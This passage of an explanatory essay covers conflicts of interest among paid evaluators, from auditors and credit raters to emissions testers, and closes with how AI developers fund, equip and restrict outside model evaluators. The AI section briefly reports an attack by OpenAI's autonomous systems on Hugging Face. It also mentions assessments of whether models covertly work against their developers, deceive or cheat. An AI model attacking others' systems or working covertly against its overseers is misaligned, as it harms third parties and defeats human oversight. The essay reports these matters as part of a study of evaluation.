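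Even so, the effect looks far smaller than in Gujarat. One likely reason is that suppliers often paid for audits without controlling them. The brand usually decided which factories needed an audit and who would pay, so an auditor who wanted more work had to satisfy the brand as well. The result was similar when Short and colleagues left out 751 audits in which the factory might have chosen the auditor. This suggests that letting a factory choose its auditor does more damage than having it pay for the audit, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

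The effect of repeat visits may also depend on the kind of audit. A returning factory inspector may keep looking at the same problems or become friendly with the managers, while a new one can spot a blocked exit on the first day. A financial auditor needs much longer to learn a company's accounts, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign one for more than a year at a time.

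## When reputation, competition and liability keep paid evaluators accurate

Few paid evaluators work under rules like Gujarat's. Auditors and rating agencies have usually argued that they don't need such rules, because one exposed false report could lose them far more business than it brought in. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that in June 2007 a stock analyst at the bank Bear Stearns quoted S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues". Within weeks, S&P and its rivals began downgrading large numbers of mortgage securities.

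### When a false report pays

An evaluator who cares only about money will stay honest if

gain from one false report < chance of detection × value of the future business lost

Suppose an evaluator would gain 1 from a false report but lose future business worth 10 if caught. The false report is profitable only if the chance of detection is below 10%. At 5%, the evaluator's expected loss is 0.5, and at 20% it is 2.

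An error counts as detected here only if it comes to light, customers blame the evaluator instead of bad luck, and they then take their business elsewhere. If an error has a 50% chance of coming to light, but customers would leave in only one in five such cases, the effective chance of detection is 10%.

Delay weakens the deterrent because the evaluator keeps earning until someone discovers the truth. Future business worth 10 could be an income of 1 a year indefinitely, discounted at 10%. If the truth takes eight years to emerge, the evaluator loses only the income after that, which is worth 4.7 today. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.93, and the false report is profitable. An employee who expects to change jobs in three years has even less to lose.

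During the delay, the evaluator can also file more false reports. If one event, such as a fall in house prices, has a 20% chance of exposing five false reports at once, the expected loss is still at most 2, but the gain rises to 5.

This calculation applies to evaluators who deliberately shade their findings. An evaluator who reached a favourable conclusion through motivated reasoning doesn't think there is anything to detect. Concern for reputation can still help if it leads the firm to have a second team check the work.

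### Many clients or one dominant product

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that an audit firm with many clients has more to lose from a false report. Companies want an auditor that lenders and investors trust, so a firm caught issuing a false report for one client may lose the others.

For example, suppose an auditor can keep a client by approving bad accounts, but has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing all its other clients. If all clients are worth the same, a firm with four others risks losing 0.2 clients on average to keep one, so it gains by approving the accounts, while a firm with 99 others risks losing 4.95 and does better to refuse.

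Arthur Andersen's collapse supports only part of this argument. Its clients left, but the risk of losing them hadn't made the firm stand up to Enron. DeAngelo treats an audit firm as a single decision-maker, but the partner in charge of an audit may depend on one client.

Clients may also avoid strict auditors. Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* describes research on audit firms that reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls, the procedures companies use to prevent errors and fraud. These reports were associated with 2.8% lower growth in a firm's client list. Firms with troubled clients might have grown more slowly anyway, but the result fits the idea that auditors have two reputations, one with investors for accuracy and another with managers for being easy to work with.

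Having many clients also gives less protection if most of an evaluator's income comes from one kind of work. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models an agency that rates both complex and simpler products. In the model, concern for reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. When too much of its income comes from complex products, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it always inflates its ratings.

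The agency gains more from inflating the ratings of complex products when they make up a larger share of its business. In a simplified example, suppose its total future business is worth 10 and inflated ratings have a 20% chance of destroying all of it, so the expected loss is 2. If inflating the ratings of complex products gains 30% of the value of that business, the gain is 0.6 when complex products make up a fifth of the total and 2.4 when they make up four-fifths. The agency has the same reputation to lose in both cases, so inflating ratings is profitable only when the share is four-fifths.

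In the model by Mathis and colleagues, an agency that investors trust can charge more for an inflated rating and has little to gain from becoming even more trusted. It may therefore spend years building a good reputation and then use it to sell inflated ratings. They point out that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before their study, other things being equal. That fits their model, but optimism about house prices could have produced the same trend.

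### Trusting investors and booms

Inflated ratings help issuers only if some investors believe them. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, therefore model two kinds of investors. Sophisticated investors allow for the rating agency's conflict of interest, while trusting investors take ratings at face value. Even a sensible investor may be trusting. For example, a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on the fund's returns has little reason to investigate each security.

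In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. The agency gets an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and offers the issuer a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. If an investment that the agency rated "good" later defaults, the agency's reputation suffers.

Booms weaken this restraint. More investors trust ratings, so a favourable one is worth more to the issuer, and fewer bad investments default, so the agency is less likely to get caught. In the earlier example, a boom that cut the chance of detection from 20% to 5% would make false reports profitable. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro note in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the value of a reputation also depends on fee income and on competition for skilled analysts, both of which change with the economy. Bolton and colleagues cite evidence that ratings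 of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

They also found that a second agency can make investors worse off. Suppose each agency is honest and identifies a bad investment 80% of the time. With one agency, the issuer of a bad investment has a 20% chance of getting a "good" rating by mistake. With two, the chance of getting at least one rises to 36%, and the issuer can leave the other rating unpublished. Two published ratings would give investors more information than one, but in much of the model this benefit is smaller than the harm from letting issuers choose which ratings to publish.

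Bolton and colleagues propose that rating agencies charge issuers before telling them the rating, and publish every rating. Charging in advance removes an agency's reward for inflating ratings, and publishing them all prevents issuers from shopping for the most favorable one. But an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to do careful work, so they also recommend supervising its methods.

Other economists think reputation works better than these models suggest. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, built a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay. They put more blame on regulations that rely on ratings, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated debt. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, had argued that these regulations let agencies profit by selling access to regulatory privileges even when their ratings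 contained little information.

Regulation could well have weakened the effect of reputation, because an inaccurate agency loses less business if investors must buy rated securities whether or not the ratings are any good. But regulation can't easily explain why agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more structured-debt business, because the same regulations applied to small issuers' securities.

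### Competition in three fields

Competition can expose an inaccurate evaluator, but it can also let clients switch to one who gives more favorable results. Studies of stock analysts, credit ratings and vehicle tests have found that competition makes evaluations more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others.

Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, studied 15 mergers of American brokerages between 1980 and 2005. When both firms had an analyst covering the same stock, the merged firm usually dismissed one of them. These stocks lost about one analyst on average, for reasons that had little to do with the companies' prospects. Hong and Kacperczyk compared these stocks with similar ones that the mergers didn't affect.

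After a merger, the average forecast became more optimistic by 0.13% of the share price, compared with an existing bias of about 2.8%. The bias rose by 0.78% of the share price for shares with five or fewer analysts, where there had been little competition, and hardly changed for shares with more than 20.

The overall estimate is imprecise, and the increase in the average forecast was only marginally significant. However, analysts at firms outside the merger also became more optimistic, so the result isn't only due to which analyst lost their job. Actual earnings did not change differently in the two groups either.

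One explanation is that when more analysts cover a company, at least one is more likely to publish bad news, and the others then find it harder to ignore. In October 2007 Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst at the brokerage Oppenheimer, warned that Citibank might go bankrupt. More than 20 analysts covered the bank, and others soon reported the same problems. Whitney became famous enough to start her own firm.

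Becker and Milbourn found the opposite effect in corporate bond ratings. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 but about a third by 2007, and its share grew faster in some industries than in others. Where its share grew more, S&P's and Moody's ratings rose and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

S&P's ratings also predicted default less well as Fitch's market share rose. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with better ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Accounting figures predicted default equally well in both situations, so Fitch doesn't seem to have grown mainly in industries where default was hard to predict.

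Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could lose by damaging its reputation. In the earlier example, if a new rival cut the value of future business from 10 to 4, a 20% chance of detection would mean an expected loss of only 0.8, so a false report would be profitable. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the data in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found that the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings depended on how they controlled for differences between industries. The evidence that competition made ordinary corporate ratings worse is therefore weaker than it first appeared.

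The evidence from vehicle tests is clearer. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Drivers there choose which private garage tests their car. A garage that passes a car that pollutes too much can win the driver's repair business, which may be worth thousands of dollars a year.

Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, from an average of 93%. That means passing about one more car out of every 100 that would otherwise fail. Three comparisons suggest that garages were competing for customers by being lenient:

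- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when other stations were nearby.
- Competition had a clear effect on cars built before the 2001 model year, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but little effect on newer ones.
- New garages responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

The small effect in New York may be misleading. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied more than 15 million tests of older vehicles in Chile, where about half of the local markets had only one testing firm. When the government let another firm into a market, the pass rate on the emissions test at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, which cut the failure rate by about half.

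The largest increase came when a monopoly ended. Another rival made little difference where several firms already competed, perhaps because most of the damage had already occurred. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they also found almost no effect, despite other signs of false readings there.

Air pollution rose by about 20% in places where a competitor arrived, which suggests that the pass rate rose because more dirty cars were passing, not because a monopoly had been failing clean ones. The government mostly added stations where the number of vehicles was growing, though, so traffic may explain part of the increase in pollution.

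### Who chooses and who can check

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can check the result | What came with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings forecasts | Investors choose whose forecasts to follow | Anyone, usually within a year | Less optimism |
| Corporate bond ratings | The borrower | Investors, often only after years | Higher, less accurate ratings, though this is disputed |
| Vehicle tests | The driver | Almost nobody outside the station | More passes |

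A company can retaliate against a critical stock analyst, but it can't stop the analyst from publishing. An analyst who is right when others are too optimistic can win investors' attention within months. By contrast, a garage that fails a polluting car on its emissions test protects people who breathe the air nearby, but those people don't choose the garage, and the driver can go elsewhere next year.

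The two conditions occur together in these examples, so comparing the three fields can't show how much each matters. The vehicle studies provide better evidence about choice. In Chile, adding a competitor gave drivers a choice of firm without making the results easier to check, and stations became more lenient. In New York, competition didn't raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. There is no equally direct evidence about checking, although the slow feedback on ratings is consistent with the calculation about delay.

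More competition among evaluators is therefore likely to help if they compete for the people who rely on the evaluation, but to do harm if they compete for the people being evaluated. Barahona and colleagues propose having firms bid to be the only testing firm in each local market. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already use this kind of system. The government could also assign drivers to stations, much as Gujarat assigned factories to auditors.

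### Legal liability

Lawsuits and fines can deter false reports even when an evaluator has little future business to lose. They change the condition to:

gain from one false report < chance of detection × (future business lost + legal penalty)

If an evaluator gains 1 from a false report and has a 20% chance of being caught and losing future business worth 4, the expected loss is 0.8, which is too small to deter the false report. Adding a penalty of 2 for being caught would raise the expected loss to 1.2, enough to deter it.

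Investors can sue American auditors, and the SEC can charge them. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases (17%) in which a company had misreported its finances. The chance may be higher for auditors who were at fault, since some of the companies had probably deceived their auditors. But the figure leaves out misreporting that the SEC never discovered.

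The SEC was less likely to charge the largest audit firms. Their audits may be better, as DeAngelo's argument predicts, or regulators may hesitate to charge firms that would be hard to replace. If regulators do hesitate, the firms with the most business to lose may face a smaller legal threat.

Private lawsuits become easier when there is public evidence of bad work. The University of Kansas's *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research showing that auditors faced more lawsuits when PCAOB inspection reports had listed deficiencies in their work. After a company goes bankrupt, lawyers can use these reports to judge the strength of their case. One of the researchers argued that fear of litigation motivates auditors to do good work. That is plausible, but an increase in lawsuits doesn't show that audits became more accurate.

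Rating agencies long faced less legal risk than auditors. They argued that ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment, and an SEC rule exempted the major agencies from the liability that auditors faced for statements in the documents used to sell new securities. The Dodd-Frank Act ended that exemption in 2010. The agencies then avoided the new liability by refusing to let issuers include ratings in those documents, and the SEC allowed issuers of asset-backed securities to leave them out.

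It isn't clear whether the threat of liability made ratings more accurate. S&P got better at detecting fraud after the financial crisis, but other reforms or the crisis itself could explain that, and the agencies were still reluctant to impose costly downgrades.

Penalties can also make an evaluator too harsh. Suppose an auditor loses a client by warning that the company may collapse, but pays a penalty of 20 times the client's value if it collapses without a warning. The auditor then gains by warning whenever the chance of collapse exceeds 5%, even though 19 out of 20 companies at that level of risk would survive. Investors would miss fewer failures but would learn less from each warning.

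Severe penalties also don't necessarily stop leniency when clients can choose among evaluators. Chile inspected its testing stations intensively and could revoke their right to operate, but stations became more lenient when a competitor arrived. Barahona and colleagues suggest that enforcement becomes less effective when every firm behaves the same way, partly because officials can no longer use unusually high pass rates to decide which station to investigate.

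## Whether readers can correct for a disclosed conflict

Disclosure leaves the conflict in place and relies on the reader to allow for it, unlike fines and lawsuits, which act on the evaluator. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. In principle, a reader who knows about a payment can subtract the bias it causes, but this helps only if the discount is in the right direction and less than twice the bias.

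To choose a discount, the reader must know which way the bias runs. Learning that Eli Lilly funded a comparison of two antidepressants won't help a doctor who doesn't know that Lilly makes Prozac. The reader also needs to know the size of the bias, which varies even within one field, as it did in Oostrom's estimates for psychiatric drugs. Finally, the reader needs to know what the evaluator left out, such as unpublished trials.

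### Advice that gets worse after a warning

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and about half of these advisers' suggestions carried a note in large type saying so. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

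| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice more exaggerated and the estimators less accurate. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average guess of estimators who read the warning was almost exactly right, but only because people in this experiment tended to undervalue the coins and the inflated advice happened to cancel that out. Their individual guesses missed by more, in both directions, than those of estimators who saw no warning.

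A second experiment, with 261 people, removed this complication by using the sale prices of four local houses, which advisers could judge fairly well. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who were paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Estimators who knew about the conflict subtracted about $25,600, compared with $11,200 for those who didn't, but the extra discount was smaller than the extra exaggeration. Those who knew earned 36% less for accuracy, and their average guess was about $8,400 higher, though the difference in guesses was not statistically significant.

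Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. One is strategic, in that an adviser who expects the reader to discount the figure can raise it in advance. The other, which they call moral licensing, is that advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

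Disclosure seems to bias advisers more reliably than it harms readers. Sunita Sah repeated the 2011 study in 2019 and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict. But according to FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, she found little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients less accurate or led them to discount the advice more.

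These experiments also mainly test deliberately biased advice. In the house-price experiment, advisers' private estimates averaged between $200,000 and $204,000 in every group, so those who suggested $255,000 knew they were exaggerating. An auditor who reaches a favourable verdict through motivated reasoning believes it, and may respond to disclosure differently. But readers could find that auditor's bias harder to correct for. Cain argues that most people think of a conflict as a temptation to lie, so they underestimate the bias of a sincere expert.

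Even a reader who expects manipulation may find a number hard to ignore. In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down, and others read that it was random. Students' answers shifted towards the figure, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

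### Pressure, norms and avoidable conflicts

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that disclosure could reduce people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure they felt to follow it. Once a client knows that the adviser earns a commission, refusing the advice means knowingly denying the adviser that money. The client may also fear that refusing will look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) examines this fear in three experiments with medical scenarios and one field experiment with real money at stake.

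This pressure should matter less for most of the evaluations discussed so far, because someone who reads a credit rating never has to face the analyst. It matters more for patients and their doctors. But mailed disclosures may do little to raise or lower trust. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues found that mailed disclosures taught patients about their doctors' ties to companies without significantly changing their trust in the doctor or the hospital.

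In other experiments, disclosure made advisers more careful. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought their role required putting clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. This could explain why students with no professional duty to anyone exaggerated so freely. It also suggests that disclosure might work better in a profession with strong standards, although experts who already think they are impartial may see nothing to correct.

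Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt the favourable laboratory results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. That is a fair objection to experiments in which readers successfully correct the advice. It is weaker when disclosure leads advisers to refuse the money, since readers then have nothing to correct. Loewenstein and Sah found that having to disclose a conflict led advisers to avoid it when they could, according to Medical Xpress (2014). A doctor can do this by refusing a drug company's gifts, but an auditor can't because the conflict comes from the audit fee itself.

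### How investors read analysts' recommendations

Real investors have had years to learn about analysts' bias, with their own money at stake. In *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) compared how large and small traders on the New York Stock Exchange responded to analysts' recommendations. They attributed trades under $20,000 to individuals and those over $50,000 to institutions, and measured whether buyers or sellers were more eager to trade. The details below come from the working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), whose main sample runs from February 1994 to July 2001.

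| Recommendation by an unaffiliated analyst | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong buy" | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| "Buy" | No clear reaction | Bought |
| "Hold" | Sold | No clear reaction |
| "Sell" or "strong sell" | Sold | Sold |

Large traders in effect read each favourable or neutral recommendation as one step lower than stated. They discounted "buys" and "strong buys" further when the analyst was affiliated with the company's underwriter. Small traders took recommendations literally and treated "buys" from affiliated and unaffiliated analysts alike.

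Small investors could have saved a lot of money by correcting crudely for analysts' lean towards "buy", even without a precise estimate of the bias. Someone who followed affiliated analysts literally for a year would have done 17.8% worse than expected given the market's returns, and someone who followed unaffiliated analysts 4.5% worse. Buying only the "strong buys" and selling everything else would have reduced those shortfalls to 3.9% and 2.5%.

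The difference between 17.8% and 4.5% overstates the harm from affiliation, because affiliated analysts cover companies that have recently sold shares, and many of those companies did badly. Among recent issuers, portfolios that followed affiliated analysts returned 11.5% over a year, compared with 13.8% for portfolios that followed unaffiliated analysts. Buying every recent issuer would have returned 15.8%.

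Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated, since finding out takes time. But that doesn't easily explain why they took every analyst's "buy" and "hold" recommendations literally, when fewer than 5% of all recommendations were to sell. They could also have relied on brokerages that never did any underwriting, which are easy to identify, but there was no sign that they did. The data end before the Global Settlement, so they don't show how small investors would respond to a prominent warning beside each recommendation.

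Small investors' failure to adjust is compatible with Agrawal and Chen's finding that returns did not depend on the size of an analyst's conflict. If institutions trade enough to set prices, prices can adjust for the bias even while some individuals buy the wrong shares. Institutions may also read the research more closely. *When Security Analysts Talk, Who Listens?* reports that both groups reacted to analysts' research, but that large investors responded more than small ones to the size of a change in a recommendation or forecast.

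### Doctors who discounted good and bad trials alike

Too much suspicion can also make a reader less accurate. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read three summaries, which varied at random in rigour (high, medium or low) and in whether they named the funder as a large drug company, named it as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention it.

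The doctors recognised the differences in rigour. They said they would be 36% less likely to prescribe a drug after a low-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one, according to MDedge. But they were also 32% less likely to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial than after one with no stated funder. Medical Xpress (2012) quotes Kesselheim as saying that they marked down high-quality and low-quality trials by similar amounts.

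The experiment may overstate the usual discount. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that the participants knew the trials were fictional and the study was about funding disclosures. This may have prompted them to look sceptical. According to NEJM Clinician, the company-funded summaries also disclosed that the lead researcher had financial ties to the company, so the doctors were reacting to more than the funding source. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a similar experiment with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

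According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), the result worried Kesselheim and colleagues because they thought a trial's methods should count for more than its funding. A large, well-run trial costs a lot, and patients gain nothing from it if their doctors don't believe it. The Incidental Economist replies that the doctors may have been rational. They can't tell from a summary whether the company withheld data or left other trials unpublished, so if those practices are more common in industry research, doctors are justified in trusting it somewhat less.

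The Cochrane review of drug trials supports discounting industry-funded results even when the trial is rigorous, because visibly worse methods did not explain why those results were more favourable.

But the same discount can't be right for every trial. In the earlier example, a company ran four identical trials, published only the best, and overstated its drug by about one standard error. That is about 0.15 standard deviations with 100 patients in each group, and about 0.05 with 1,000. A doctor who subtracts 0.15 from both results will correct the small trial but leave the large one about 0.10 too low, which is twice the original error. If the company published all four trials, there is no selection to correct, and the discount introduces an error of 0.15.

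Specialists who have the full paper may not adjust for a disclosed conflict. John and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly varied whether reviewers at a medical journal saw the authors' disclosures. Seeing them had no effect on how reviewers rated the quality of real manuscripts. It also didn't change their recommendations, according to Maderer (2019), in *Study*. The reviewers may have been able to judge the work well enough without the disclosures, or they may not have known how to use them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knew which manuscripts were biased.

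### When disclosure helps

Expertise seems to help readers correct for a conflict mainly when it comes with feedback. A fund manager reads the same analysts for years, knows that they lean towards "buy", and can check their old recommendations against share prices. A doctor may know far more about medicine than the manager knows about any company, but rarely learns whether a particular trial exaggerated a drug's benefit. Cain likewise expects disclosure to help institutional investors and experienced lawyers more than patients or home buyers. Ethical Systems' research overview, *Conflicts of Interest*, cites evidence that disclosure may work better when readers are experienced or can punish a biased adviser.

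To be useful, a disclosure must also identify which result would benefit the payer, since a company's name alone may not reveal it. This information matters most when the result goes against the payer's interest. If a company's own trial finds that its drug is no better than a rival drug, a reader who discounts that finding because of the funding is correcting in the wrong direction.

A funding disclosure cannot replace missing results. A doctor who knew the sponsor of every published antidepressant trial would still have missed most of the negative trials. Kesselheim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and called for open protocols and data, an end to selective reporting, and independent review of outcomes. A disclosure standard for AI evaluators has the same limit if it covers payments but not the tests and findings left out of a report.

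## How AI developers pay, supply and limit their outside evaluators

An AI developer can influence an outside evaluation without paying for it, because the developer controls the model, much of the evidence and often the computing power needed for the tests. An evaluator with no fee to disclose may still depend on the developer for all three.

### Who tests the models

Several nonprofits test the most advanced models. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, Transluce investigates behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and SecureBio works on biological risks. Apollo Research looks for signs that models secretly work against the people who built them. Companies do some of this work too, including Goodfire, which analyses the calculations inside models, and the consulting firm Accenture. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart,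 CAISI, test models for their governments. Ranking sites such as Artificial Analysis and LMArena compare models for people choosing which to use.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, but the institutes need the developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. An evaluator whom a developer turns away can't test an unreleased model, whereas a credit rating agency without a contract can still rate a company from its public accounts.

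Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. The testers included METR, Apollo Research and both government institutes.

### Fees, free computing and other business

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to compensate all its outside assessors with direct payment, free use of its models or both. Some decline. No payment depends on the results.

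That condition removes the most obvious reason to write a favourable report, but evaluators can still hope for further work. The same hope gives auditors a reason to please their clients. In the negotiation experiments by Moore and colleagues, even agents paid a flat fee favoured their clients.

METR's funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it does use "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the small pieces of text that developers count to measure and charge for the use of their models. METR uses the free tokens for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so the subsidy covers more than the cost of testing the donor's own products.

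Free tokens are a financial benefit that a generous donor could replace. Access to unreleased models is harder to replace, because only the developer can grant it. METR has some protection because it has worked with five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), so losing one would not end its work. But very few companies build models this advanced, and METR would have no substitute for a developer that denied it access.

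Investment can also tie an evaluator to a developer. Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors. In November 2026 Goodfire became one of the assessors of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a later report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Anthropic's investment would give Goodfire a reason to be harsh on OpenAI, while the chance of a sale to OpenAI would give it a reason to be friendly. The refusal suggests that the second motive is weaker than the price implies, although Goodfire could still accept a later offer.

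An evaluator may also have other business with the developer. Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator in October 2026, less than a year after the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients. Accenture therefore has an interest in those clients trusting the models. Ranking sites face a similar conflict when they sell services to the companies whose models they rank. LMArena, which ranks models by having users vote between pairs of answers, launched an evaluation service in 2025 that model developers can buy. Indian rating agencies gave inflated ratings to companies that bought their consulting, although a service like LMArena's can succeed without anyone distorting a ranking.

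### What the earlier contracts allowed

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get the company's written approval for any publication. OpenAI said it reviewed submissions for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it listed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that had been published after such a review.

The very broad definition of confidential information covered the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date, including the assessor's own work with that model. It also covered the terms of the contract, so the assessor could not freely tell readers how much control OpenAI had over the report, and readers could not take that control into account.

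METR obtained deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer provided its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and drew its own conclusions, but each company could decide how much of the evidence readers would see.

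### Anthropic's pledge

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The timing was partly due to an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The details shook the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

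Anthropic put its pledge into effect in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team of embedded evaluators from METR, who work inside the company. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally.

METR meets the criterion on equity and takes no fee, but the "operationally" part is difficult to meet. Anthropic supplied the six METR employees with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An embedded evaluator can hardly avoid depending on its host for these things.

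*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

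These terms are better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, but they did not cover all of METR's work at Anthropic that autumn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which left the report much less complete than a reader would expect from the October terms. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

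Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose assignments differ considerably.

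| | Assignment | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, records and employees |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | One large training run in the first phase |
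| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |

METR chooses its own priorities within the training run. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it has also agreed in principle to let METR test its monitoring systems again.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest payment terms. Transluce and its staff take no money, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. METR's general policy also rules out money from OpenAI. OpenAI is providing Apollo Research with tools and computing power, but that doesn't show whether it also pays Apollo a fee. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because the project's main readers are the client's own researchers. A company may learn a great deal from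 such work, but the public should not treat it as an independent check.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who joins the pilot, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to screen outsiders before showing them valuable secrets. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a persistent critic, and the remaining evaluators would know that it could.

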